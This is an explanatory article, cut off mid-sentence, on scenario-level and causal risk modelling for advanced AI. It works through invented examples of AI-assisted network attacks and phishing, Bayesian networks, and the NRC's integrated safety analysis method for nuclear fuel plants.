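# Scenario-level risk models for evaluating advanced AI

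## Capabilities, scenarios and risk

A scenario-level risk model is a list of sequences of events that could end in harm. Its builders estimate separately how likely each sequence is and how much damage it would do, without trying to model everything that links the sequences. Engineers have built such models, and more elaborate ones, for nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft. US law requires plants that make nuclear fuel to carry out a version called integrated safety analysis. Researchers have recently begun to build similar models for advanced AI.

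Part of the demand for risk modelling comes from regulation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul AI Safety Summit commitments all recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess the risks to society, but mostly don't specify how. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what qualifies.

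AI companies usually set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, attach safeguards to each threshold, and run evaluations to see whether a system has crossed one, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds apply to capabilities, which are only a source of risk and not the risk itself.

### Capability and risk

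An AI system's skill at finding security flaws in software is a capability. It is also a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, just as a tank of uranium solution is. For harm to occur, somebody has to act. For example, a criminal group might use the system to look for a way into a company's network, get in, spread to the important machines, lock the company's files and demand money. This sequence is a scenario. The group's attempt on the network is the initiating event, and the company's losses are the harm. Risk includes both the whole sequence and how likely it is.

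Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish hazard from risk using the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They express risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as desired but never zero. Similarly, two AI systems with identical test scores can pose different risks if one company sells access to anybody and the other checks its customers and watches for misuse.

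A capability evaluation measures how well a system does a task under test conditions. Suppose the system finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a test set. Nobody can work out from that score how many criminal groups will try to use the system, whether their targets run software with similar flaws, whether the groups can manage the rest of the attack, or what a successful attack costs. The score may not even isolate the capability, since performance on one benchmark can reflect several abilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of likelihood and harm.

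Capability evaluations are still useful. The score of 60 is evidence about one number in the scenario, the chance that a group using the system gets into the network. A capability test comes closest to settling a question about risk when the system cannot do a task at all, because the system then presumably adds nothing to the scenarios that need that task from it.

### Risk as a set of triplets

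Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk is the one that most later work starts from. They hold that a risk analysis consists of answers to three questions:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of them,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

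Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences that include $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and harm to reputation. The consequence *x* therefore need not be a single number. In the same talk, he recommends starting with a clear description of the "as planned" scenario, in which nothing goes wrong. Each risk scenario then departs from the plan at an initiating event and continues to an end state. For the flaw-finding system, the plan might be that companies use it to repair their own software.

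Without the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk reduces to a set of scenario and consequence pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), which they offer in a footnote as a formal definition of hazard. By that definition, a capability score alone does not describe even a hazard, because it specifies neither a scenario nor a consequence.

Each entry in a list of scenarios is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and "network attack" covers many different attacks. Kaplan and Garrick therefore ask for categories that do not overlap, so that no event counts twice. They also concede that no list is complete, and propose adding a category called "other", with its own probability, for whatever the analysts have not thought of.

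### The working formula

To get from triplets to a figure for a year, Murray and colleagues multiply three quantities:

risk per year = initiating events per year × probability that the sequence completes × harm per completed sequence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminal groups attempt the network attack 10 times a year, 2% of attempts end with locked files that the company cannot recover, and each success costs $5 million. The risk is then 10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $1 million a year. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of groups and the attempts each one makes, so the 10 might be 5 groups making 2 attempts each.

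The $1 million is an average over many years. At 0.2 successes a year, the typical year costs nothing and roughly every fifth year costs $5 million. An attack that causes $5 billion of damage once in 5,000 years also averages $1 million a year, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. This is why Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence. They prefer "probability *and* consequence", and want the analyst to show both for every scenario. The product is still useful for adding up scenarios or comparing the effects of two safeguards, as long as the analyst reports the triplets with it.

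Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of confidence given the evidence. That confidence depends on what the assessor knows. In their example, somebody put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox, and the man, not knowing, would have said that reaching in was not risky. Murray and colleagues note that little data exists on harm directly traceable to AI, so most figures in an AI risk model are degrees of confidence about frequencies that nobody has yet observed. An estimate such as "10 attempts a year" is therefore more accurately written as a range. If an assessor is 90% sure that the true figure is between 3 and 30, and holds everything else fixed, the risk is between $300,000 and $3 million a year.

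### Event trees

Analysts usually get a figure like the 2% by breaking the sequence into steps. An event tree does this forwards in time, starting from an initiating event and splitting wherever more than one outcome is possible. In a reactor's event tree, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Event tree*, the splits are plant systems that either perform their function or fail, and every path ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core.

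For the network attack, let there be three splits. A group gets into the network in 40% of attempts. Once in, it reaches the critical machines before the security staff notice in 25% of cases. Once there, it locks the files, and in 20% of cases the company cannot restore them. Multiplying along the worst path gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02, the 2% used above. The other paths end somewhere too:

| End state | Calculation | Times per year | Harm each time | Harm per year |
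|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group never gets in | 10 × 0.6 | 6 | $0 | $0 |
| Staff catch the intruders | 10 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 3 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Company restores its files | 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.8 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Company cannot restore its files | 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.2 | $5 million | $1 million |

The expected loss totals $1.55 million a year, so counting only the worst outcome missed more than a third of it. Adding up the frequencies from the bottom of the table gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve: a loss of $5 million or more 0.2 times a year, $500,000 or more once a year, and $50,000 or more four times a year.

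The tree can also use the results of the capability evaluation. Suppose that without the AI system the groups would get in 20% of the time instead of 40%. The worst outcome would then cost an average of $500,000 a year. That is the baseline risk, and the other $500,000 is the uplift, the part that the AI system adds. If the system also attracts newcomers, and there would have been 5 attempts a year without it instead of 10, the baseline is only $250,000 and the uplift is $750,000. A test of flaw-finding could help an assessor estimate the rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, but it could not reveal the rise in attempts from 5 to 10.

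Every percentage in the tree is conditional on the steps before it. The 25% is the chance that a group that has already got in will reach the critical machines. Such groups are probably more skilled than those that failed to get in, so an assessor who used the figure for an average group would underestimate the risk.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted outcome at the top and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) compare this to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime from the evidence. Events are joined by gates, most of which are of two kinds. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs only one.

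The handbook's example of an AND gate is a site that loses all its own direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. Suppose each generator fails one time in 100 when needed, the battery fails one time in 1,000 (these figures are invented), and the failures are independent. The site then loses power with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in ten million. If a site instead needed all three devices to work, the same failures, with the same probabilities, would sit under an OR gate, and the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999), or about 2.1%.

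Most fault trees combine AND and OR gates. For example, at the last split in the network attack, the company could fail to restore its files in either of two ways. The intruders destroy the online backup (40%) AND the offline copy is unusable (40%); OR the staff cannot rebuild the systems even with good data (5%). The AND gate gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. For the OR gate, we add 16% and 5% and subtract the overlap of 0.8%. The result is 20.2%, close to the 20% in the event tree.

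An event tree lays out what may follow from an attack, and a fault tree under each split accounts for the probability of that split. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its glossary entry for *Top event*, describes the events at which an event tree splits as "the starting point of the fault tree". Jackson and colleagues credit the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with the first large-scale use of both methods on a complex engineered system. Neither method is exhaustive. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst judges most credible, and only those that lead to its one top event.

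### Separate scores or a connected model

The 16% came from multiplying two probabilities, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose one stolen administrator password opens both the online and the offline backup. Once the intruders have destroyed the first, the chance of losing the second might be 90% rather than 40%. The AND gate then gives 36%, the whole fault tree gives about 39%, and the annual cost of the worst outcome rises from $1 million to nearly $2 million.

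Within a single scenario, the repair is easy: the analyst notices the password and writes 90%. It is harder when the same password, criminal group or AI system appears in a dozen scenarios that were scored separately, because no line of the list shows the connection. Scenarios can also affect one another. A company that pays a ransom helps to finance the next attempt, so the 10 attempts a year are no longer a fixed input.

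One response is to model the connections. Jackson and colleagues compare scenario-based estimation with a proposal built on Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each variable depends explicitly on the variables that feed into it. Such a network can represent the shared password directly, but someone has to specify all the dependencies. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them and that the computation becomes heavy as networks grow. A full causal model, which could be used to compute the effect of changing any variable, would be even more demanding.

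Can a decision about an AI system, such as whether to release it or which safeguards to add, be based on separately scored scenarios, or does it require a model of how everything in them connects?

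## How much causal structure a risk model needs

Risk models range from a list of separately scored scenarios to a model of everything that connects them, with several kinds in between. Each added connection lets an analyst answer more questions but usually requires estimating more numbers. The table orders six kinds of model by how much causal structure they include, using the network attack as the example.

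| Kind of model | What it contains | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Events in order, in words | How could criminals lock a company's files? |
| Scored sequence | The same events, with rough scores for likelihood and harm | Which of a dozen attacks deserves attention first? |
| Chain with step probabilities | The chance of each step, given the steps before it | How many attacks a year will succeed? |
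| Bayesian network | Variables that depend on one another, including causes that several steps share | The online backup is gone. How likely is it that the offline copy is gone too? |
| Interventional model | A network whose arrows all stand for causes | How many attacks would succeed if the AI company withdrew its system? |
| Dynamic model with feedback | Variables that change over time and act back on one another | If companies pay ransoms this year, how many attacks will follow next year? |

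Even a narrative can be useful for a decision. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to name its events, the conditions it needs, and the barriers that may hold or fail. Someone who has written these down for the network attack knows that the offline backup is the barrier against the worst outcome, and can check the backup without estimating any probability.

Scores rank scenarios. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, scores impact and likelihood on common scales so that readers can compare a pandemic with a cyber attack. But the scales are coarse, so they can miss large changes in risk. If one likelihood category runs from 1% to 10%, and a new AI system raises an attack's chance of success from 2% to 3%, the score stays the same even though the expected harm has risen by half.

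A chain with step probabilities would reflect that change. It also gives a first estimate of how much a safeguard reduces risk. If better monitoring cut the share of intruders who reach the critical machines from 25% to 10%, the worst outcome of the network attack would happen 0.08 times a year instead of 0.2. This assumes that the company would still be unable to restore its files in 20% of the cases where intruders reach those machines. But better monitoring might mostly catch the less skilled groups, and those that got through would then be better at destroying backups. The chain can't account for this because it leaves out the attackers' skill, which affects every step.

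### What a scenario leaves out

Every scenario contains a causal claim. Anyone who writes that a group gets into the network and then reaches the critical machines is claiming that the first event makes the second possible, and that keeping the group out would prevent both. An assessment "without full causal modelling" still includes claims like these, but leaves out shared causes, interactions and feedback.

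A shared cause is a single factor that affects several steps, such as a stolen password that opens both backups. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, help with writing malicious software may be much more useful to a group that can hide the software from the company's defences than to one that can't. Feedback occurs when the result of one attack affects later ones, as when a ransom pays for the next attack. Leaving out a connection is also an assumption, either that its effect is zero or that the step probabilities already average over it correctly.

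### When incident counts mislead

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much one missing connection can matter. Of 10,000 attackers, 20% are skilled and the rest are novices. 80% of the skilled attackers use an AI system, compared with only 20% of the novices.

| Group | Attackers | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with AI | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |
| Skilled, without AI | 400 | 160 | 40% |
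| Novice, with AI | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| Novice, without AI | 6,400 | 128 | 2% |

An investigator who records only whether each attacker used AI will find that 27.5% of users succeeded (880 of 3,200), compared with 4.2% of non-users (288 of 6,800). AI appears to make an attacker more than six times as likely to succeed.

If every attacker had AI, the 2,000 skilled ones would succeed 50% of the time and the 8,000 novices 5% of the time, which gives 1,400 successes, or 14%. If nobody had AI, there would be 960 successes, or 9.6%. So AI multiplies the overall success rate by about 1.5. Its effect looked larger in the counts because half of the users were skilled, compared with 6% of the non-users.

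A company deciding whether to withdraw the system could make a serious mistake if it relied on the share of successful attacks that involved AI. That share is three quarters (880 of 1,168), but if the same attackers carried on without AI, successes would fall by only 18%, from 1,168 to 960. The counts would instead understate AI's effect if skilled attackers had little use for it and mostly novices used it.

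The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates the questions involved here into three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) labels association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what we would expect after seeing something: given that an attacker used AI, how likely is success? The answer is 27.5%. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody changed something: if every attacker had AI, how likely would success be? The answer is 14%. Pearl writes the first as P(success | AI) and the second as P(success | do(AI)). *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares the "do" to a randomised controlled trial, in which the experimenter, rather than the patient, decides who takes the drug. It gives this formula for getting from one to the other:

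P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here *x* is having AI, *y* is success and *z* is skill. We weight the success rate with AI at each skill level by that level's share of all attackers: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14. The raw count instead weights the same two rates by each level's share of AI users, which is one half: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.275.

The formula gives the right answer only if *z* covers everything that influences both the use of AI and success. If rich groups buy more AI and would also succeed more often than others without it, adjusting for skill alone is not enough. The formula also needs records of AI use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.), written after a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. An analyst without such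 records would have to rely on experiments or experts' estimates. Still, adding one variable corrected the error in this example without a model of everything else.

Pearl's third level is about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a skilled group that used AI and succeeded would have succeeded without it. The success rates are not enough to answer this. Out of 100 skilled groups, 50 would succeed with AI and 40 without. The probability that the group would have succeeded anyway is 80% if those 40 are all among the 50, and zero if they are all among the other 50. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), each level requires stricter assumptions than the one below it, and counterfactual questions require knowledge of the underlying deterministic relationships between the variables. A court deciding who is liable for one attack might need to answer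 a counterfactual question, but a company deciding whether to release a system mostly needs the second level.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), some months before the workshop paper, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk has become intolerable. They object that AI companies' existing thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs and rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They instead suggest breaking a threshold down into variables that can be estimated and connecting them in a network.

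Each variable is a node with a set of possible states. An arrow runs from a parent node to a child node that depends on it. A node without parents needs a probability for each of its states. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each state for every combination of its parents' states.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords, money or access. The outcome in their example is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The variables that influence it include the AI's command of language and the company's email filter. A version with just these two parents, and invented probabilities, might have the following table:

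| AI's writing | Email filter | Chance that an employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Weak | 30% |
| Expert | Strong | 6% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 1% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI writes at expert level and an 80% chance that a company has a strong filter. Weighting the four rows by these probabilities gives an overall chance of 6.8%. If a capability evaluation shows that the AI writes at expert level, the overall chance rises to 10.8%.

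The same calculation can also estimate causes from outcomes. If an employee opens a malicious email before the evaluation, the probability that the company has a weak filter rises from 20% to 59%. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning, and would use it to find which combinations of conditions are most likely to lead to intolerable risk. They would also vary one input at a time to see which matters most. With an expert-level AI, raising the share of strong filters from 80% to 90% lowers the chance of an opened email from 10.8% to 8.4%.

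That last figure predicts the effect of an intervention, so it depends on the arrows representing causes. Nothing in this small network influences the filter, so observing a strong filter and installing one give the same estimate. In a larger network, well-run companies might have both better filters and more careful employees. Without a node for how well a company is run, an analyst would credit the filter with some of the employees' effect, just as the investigator credited AI with the attackers' skill.

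The filter is also a node, so the network can represent how attack and defence interact. In the table, a strong filter cuts the chance that an email is opened to a tenth when the writing is ordinary, but only to a fifth when the writing is expert. A chain with one fixed probability for the filter could not represent this difference.

The full network would end in a node for the threshold, with states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". It would output a probability for each state, such as a 5% chance that the risk is intolerable. A regulator could require an audit at one probability and a pause at a higher one. Jackson and colleagues regard what counts as intolerable as a question for society that no statistical method can answer.

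They also collect evidence for filling in the tables. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, compared with about the same share for emails from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. An AI model in the same study detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. They also report that recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment is fairly good evidence for one table because it compares messages directly. The rise in attacks is much weaker evidence about AI because many other things changed in those five years.

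Where data is scarce, experts supply the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues suggest giving each estimate the weight of a certain number of imaginary cases. If an expert's estimate of 30% counts as 20 cases, and real records then show 8 opened emails out of 80, the combined estimate is (6 + 8) / (20 + 80), or 14%. The paper lists handling scarce data among the advantages of Bayesian networks. But until records arrive, the network's output is no better than the experts' guesses.

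Nobody has yet used the method to assess a real AI system's risk. The phishing diagram is an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues mention only small "toy" networks of their own. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn an evaluation result into a probability. The proposal depends on this conversion, as does any chain whose step probabilities come from evaluations.

### Loops

The arrows in a Bayesian network may not form a loop. *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2013) describes how a modeller puts the variables in order and chooses each one's parents only from those before it, which rules out loops. The probability of any complete set of states is then the product of one entry from each variable's probability table. Phishing does not fit this pattern. Better filters lead attackers to change their tactics, and the new tactics lead companies to improve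 their filters, so neither variable can come first in the order.

A modeller can get round the ban on cycles by giving each variable a separate copy for every month, so that this month's filter influences next month's tactics. Over a year, a network of 10 variables becomes one of 120 nodes. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues call such additions feasible but warn that they greatly increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty. The alternatives are to keep the model static and update it often, or to simulate attackers and defenders as agents that respond to one another.

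Mapping feedback loops can be useful without any of these calculations. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends asking which loops amplify harm and which dampen it, to find places where a small intervention would have a large effect. The paper does not present the map as a way to make exhaustive predictions. An analyst who draws the loop from ransoms to new attacks has a reason to consider a rule against paying ransoms, even without estimating the rule's effect.

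### The case for fewer parameters

The number of probabilities in a node's table grows exponentially with its number of parents. A two-state node with *k* two-state parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of parent states. That is 4 for two parents, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. More states per node increase the number further. In the phishing proposal, the node for the increase in the volume of attacks has four states. If it had three parents with four states each, its table would have 64 rows with three independent numbers in each, or 192 in total.

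*Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) describes a network of 24 variables that needs 95 probabilities. If each variable had two states and could depend on any combination of the others, the total would be about 16.8 million. But 95 is still a lot to ask of experts, and three nodes with four parents each account for 48 of them.

A model with *n* parameters also has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, so a model with 5 parameters has 10 and one with 10 parameters has 45. The workshop paper reports that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But modelling the correlations can add parameters so uncertain that it defeats the purpose. The paper presents this as a strong practical argument for keeping models small.

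A simpler option works in some cases. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, connected mainly by the AI system's general capability. A modeller could add a two-state "capability" node as a parent of every step. Each step then needs two probabilities and the node needs one, for a total of 21, compared with 10 for a plain chain. The extra node captures the correlation that the modeller has reason to expect, though it does not capture every correlation.

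### Does more detail improve the estimate?

The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that, for many questions, a model should break the path from hazard to harm into parts. They disagreed about how finely to break it up.

A detailed model, such as a large event tree or network, can capture dependencies that a coarse model averages away, as the attacker example shows. Breaking a scenario into smaller steps may also produce questions that someone can answer. Hardly anyone could estimate how often AI-assisted attacks will cause $5 million of damage next year, but a security tester may well know how often intruders get past a certain kind of login.

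Several participants, however, doubted that current data justifies the extra complexity. They worried that when the evidence is sparse or biased, a detailed model gives a false sense of accuracy, and its results can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A simpler model might at least get the order of magnitude right.

Breaking a scenario into steps improves an estimate when people know considerably more about the steps than about the whole, and when their errors don't all go in the same direction. If an expert's estimate for each step is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product of five such estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If the expert is too pessimistic by that much at every step, the product will be wrong by a factor of 32. Someone who could estimate the whole sequence directly to within a factor of four would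 do better not to break it up.

The experts did not settle the disagreement, and observation is unlikely to settle it for AI risk, because the catastrophes in the models have not happened. A modeller can still test whether a given detail matters. If the result barely changes across a parameter's plausible range, a rough value is enough. If adding a plausible variable would reverse a decision, as skill might reverse the decision on whether to withdraw the AI system, the variable belongs in the model even if its value is uncertain.

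### Using several models

Workshop participants came closer to agreeing that the field should expect to use many models instead of one. One reason is that different decisions need different models. To judge whether a system has crossed a threshold, an assessor needs a model that is clear about what happens near the threshold, and probably a cautious estimate. To choose between safeguards, the assessor needs an accurate account of how each one would reduce harm, but may need only a rough idea of the size of the effects.

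The other reason is that models with different assumptions can be checked against one another. Suppose one model estimates the annual loss from phishing at $2 million and another at $20 million, but in both, better filters prevent the most harm, followed by staff training and then insurance checks. A company can buy the filters without knowing which total is right. A regulator with a limit of $10 million a year cannot rely on the shared ranking, but it can look for the assumption that makes the estimates differ and investigate it.

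The workshop paper compares this approach with weather forecasting, where forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. This works because forecasters can test their models against the weather every day. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record on which to base weights. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share inputs. For example, three models that use the same experts' estimate of how many criminals will adopt AI will all be wrong if that estimate is wrong.

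## Integrated safety analysis in nuclear fuel plants

In the United States, plants that enrich uranium or make it into reactor fuel must show they are safe with a list of scenarios, each assessed separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted such lists since the 2000s. Its staff have compared them with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which reactor operators use to estimate how often each accident would happen and to combine the estimates into overall risk figures. The comparison matters for AI because the staff judged the lists good enough for one kind of decision but not another.

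A fuel plant is in large part a chemical plant. Its main hazards are toxic chemicals and uranium, which can start an accidental chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction keeps going if there is enough uranium in a compact enough shape. Water makes this easier because it slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. The reaction releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. Most of the serious accidents on the plants' lists would harm workers rather than the public.

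### Where the requirement came from

In May 1991, a plant that made low-enriched fuel came close to a criticality accident. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Rulemaking*, a memo to the NRC's commissioners, says this incident led the agency to review its rules for such plants. A chemical accident that killed a worker also prompted the review. NRC's *A Comparison of Integrated Safety Analysis and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2010) dates that accident to 1988, while the industry's account dates it to January 1986.

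The chemical industry already used process hazard analysis for this kind of problem. NRC's *Integrated Safety Analysis Guidance Document* (2001) explains the reasoning behind it. After a serious accident, a company would fix the cause, but this did little to prevent the next, unrelated accident. To prevent that one, the company had to examine the whole plant systematically.

In 1996 the industry's own trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), petitioned the NRC to require fuel plants to carry out an integrated safety analysis (ISA) or an acceptable alternative. Callan's staff wanted the results in the plant's licence, because they feared that without formal commitments the basis for a plant's safety would become uncertain over time. The industry wanted the results kept at the plant instead, where inspectors could read them.

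The outcome was a compromise. According to the NRC's *Integrated Safety Analysis (ISA) and ISA Summary*, a plant submits a summary of its analysis for approval. The public can read the summary, but it does not become part of the licence, and the full analysis stays on site. The NRC published the final rule in September 2000 as Subpart H of its regulations in 10 CFR Part 70. The rule applies to plants that hold more than a critical mass of enriched uranium or plutonium, and existing plants had until October 2004 to finish their analyses.

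### From a hazard to a maintained safeguard

The 2010 comparison includes a small invented process that can illustrate each step of an ISA. A solution of 5% enriched uranium flows through a tank, two ten-foot lengths of pipe, two valves and two flanges (joints between pipes). A low wall, called a dike, surrounds the equipment and can hold everything that might spill. The shape of the area inside the dike prevents the solution from going critical, but the solution would go critical in the sump, a pit outside the dike.

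A team of specialists identifies the hazards, including dangerous materials and conditions and outside threats such as floods, tornadoes, earthquakes and accidents at neighbouring factories. In the example, the hazard is the uranium solution.

**Listing the accident sequences.** The team usually goes through the plant one workstation or piece of equipment at a time, working out how its operation could depart from normal and what would follow. NRC guidance suggests starting with a method that finds a wide range of accidents, then drawing fault trees for the most serious ones. In the example's two sequences, solution escapes either because the equipment leaks or because operators overfill it during a transfer. In both, the dike already has an unnoticed leak, so the solution runs into the sump. The team may drop sequences that are not credible or that could not cause serious harm.

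Part 70 sorts serious consequences into "high" and "intermediate", with different thresholds for workers and for people outside the plant. Radiation thresholds are numerical, while chemical thresholds use descriptions such as "endanger the life". For example, a radiation dose of more than 25 rem to a worker is at least an intermediate consequence. A criticality accident in the sump would give nearby workers a fatal dose, so its consequences are high.

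**Choosing the safeguards.** For each serious sequence, the plant designates "items relied on for safety", which prevent the accident or limit its harm. An item can be a piece of equipment, a structure or something that staff do. In the example, these could be the tank and pipes, the dike, and the operators' procedure for transferring solution. The plant must also identify any item that is the only protection against a serious accident.

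A plant must show that high-consequence accident sequences are "highly unlikely" and intermediate-consequence ones "unlikely". Part 70 does not define these terms, so each plant proposes definitions for the NRC to approve, and most have chosen numerical ones. In its guidance, the NRC interprets "highly unlikely" as less than one such accident in the whole industry every 100 years, and translates this into a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year for each sequence, or once in 100,000 years. The two figures agree if the industry has about 1,000 such sequences. Part 70 also requires every process to stay below criticality in all normal and credible abnormal conditions.

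The 2001 guidance warns that an ISA can identify the right safeguards but cannot ensure that they work. Plants therefore also need what Part 70 calls management measures, such as maintenance, inspections, training, audits and control over changes to equipment. In the example, the measure is an inspection of the dike every two years.

Plants send the NRC an updated summary of their integrated safety analysis every year, including any changes to the items relied on for safety. They also keep logs of failures, which help inspectors decide where to look.

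### What "integrated" means

Part 70 defines "integrated" as "joint consideration of, and protection from, all relevant hazards", including radiation, criticality, fire and chemicals. This legal meaning is narrower than the single model of the whole plant that the word suggests.

When specialists analyze each hazard separately, they can miss ways that a safeguard against one hazard could contribute to an accident involving another. For example, a fire specialist might want sprinklers in a room containing uranium that a criticality specialist had judged safe because no water could get in. A small fire could then set off the sprinklers, and the water could make a chain reaction possible. Hazards can also interact when a chemical accident disrupts the process next door, or when workers send material from one process to another by mistake.

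A team that notices the sprinkler problem can add to its list a scenario in which a fire starts, the sprinklers come on, water reaches the uranium and a chain reaction begins. The team can do this without modeling every way that fire, water and uranium could affect one another, so the list covers only the interactions that somebody thought of. This weakness matters less in a plant with few interactions, and the NRC staff report that many fuel processes are reasonably isolated from one another because plants work in batches.

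### Deriving the risk index

Most plants estimate likelihood with a risk index, a whole number that stands for a power of ten. An index of −3 means 10⁻³ per year, or once in 1,000 years. The staff derive the method from a formula for how often two things go wrong together.

Let λₚ be the number of times a year that the process leaks, and λ_d the number of times a year that the dike fails. Let τ_d be the average time, in years, before somebody discovers and repairs a failed dike. The accident happens when the process leaks while the dike is already in a failed state. If U_d is the fraction of the time that the dike spends in that state, then:

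accident frequency ≈ λₚ × U_d

On average, the dike works for 1/λ_d years and then stays failed for τ_d years, so

U_d = τ_d / (τ_d + 1/λ_d)

When failures are rare, τ_d is tiny compared with 1/λ_d. The fraction is then close to λ_d × τ_d, which gives

accident frequency ≈ λₚ × λ_d × τ_d

Taking logarithms to base ten turns the multiplication into addition:

index of the sequence = log λₚ + log λ_d + log τ_d

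An engineer can therefore score a sequence by adding three whole numbers. The approximation for U_d always overstates the risk, but only by 0.3% for a dike that fails once in 333 years and stays failed for one year. A more serious limitation is that the formula treats the leak and the dike's failure as independent, although an earthquake could cause both.

The scores usually depend only on the type of safeguard:

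| Type of safeguard | Example | Typical score | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A dike | −3 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Active | A control that stops a process when the temperature is out of range | −2 | Once in 100 years |
| Administrative | A procedure that operators follow during a transfer | −1 | Once in 10 years |

The third number in the sum depends on how often staff inspect the dike. If they inspect it every two years, a failure lasts one year on average before they find it, and the score is 0, the logarithm of 1. If they inspected it every ten weeks, a failure would last about five weeks, or a tenth of a year, and the score would be −1. Inspecting ten times as often therefore lowers the index by one point.

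### How the plants did their analyses

By 2010 there were nine integrated safety analyses. Six used a risk index, and one used qualitative criteria instead of numerical likelihoods to judge whether its safeguards were reliable. The other two calculated accident frequencies with event trees and fault trees, as a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does. They differed from a PRA mainly in their simplifying assumptions and in not adding up the frequencies.

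Those simplifications usually made accidents look worse than they would be. Plants often assumed, without calculating the dose, that any chemical release or criticality accident would have high consequences. To estimate harm outside the fence, they typically assumed that a light wind was blowing straight at the victim in very stable air, which disperses a plume slowly. The NRC staff calculate that allowing for other wind directions and air conditions could reduce the estimated frequency of serious harm to that person by a factor of 100 or more.

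Some plants also left working safeguards out of their ISAs, so the ISAs overstate the risk. A plant must maintain any safeguard it designates as an item relied on for safety and report changes to it, so a plant that already has enough designated items has little reason to add another.

Other practices could make an ISA's results too optimistic. Some ISAs used a single value for every human error, whether the task was easy or hard. Some missed accident sequences or wrongly dismissed them as not credible. Dividing all of an ISA's results by a standard safety factor therefore can't correct them.

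### The leaking dike, scored twice

The staff use the uranium process to compare PRA with the risk index. Their PRA starts with leak frequencies from a database for similar plants, one for each of six components: the tank, two valves, two flanges and the piping. Together, these components leak 0.012 times a year, or about once in 83 years. Based on hypothetical plant experience, the dike fails 0.003 times a year and operators overfill the system 0.005 times a year.

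Since the dike stays failed for an average of one year, the chance that it is in a failed state at any given moment is

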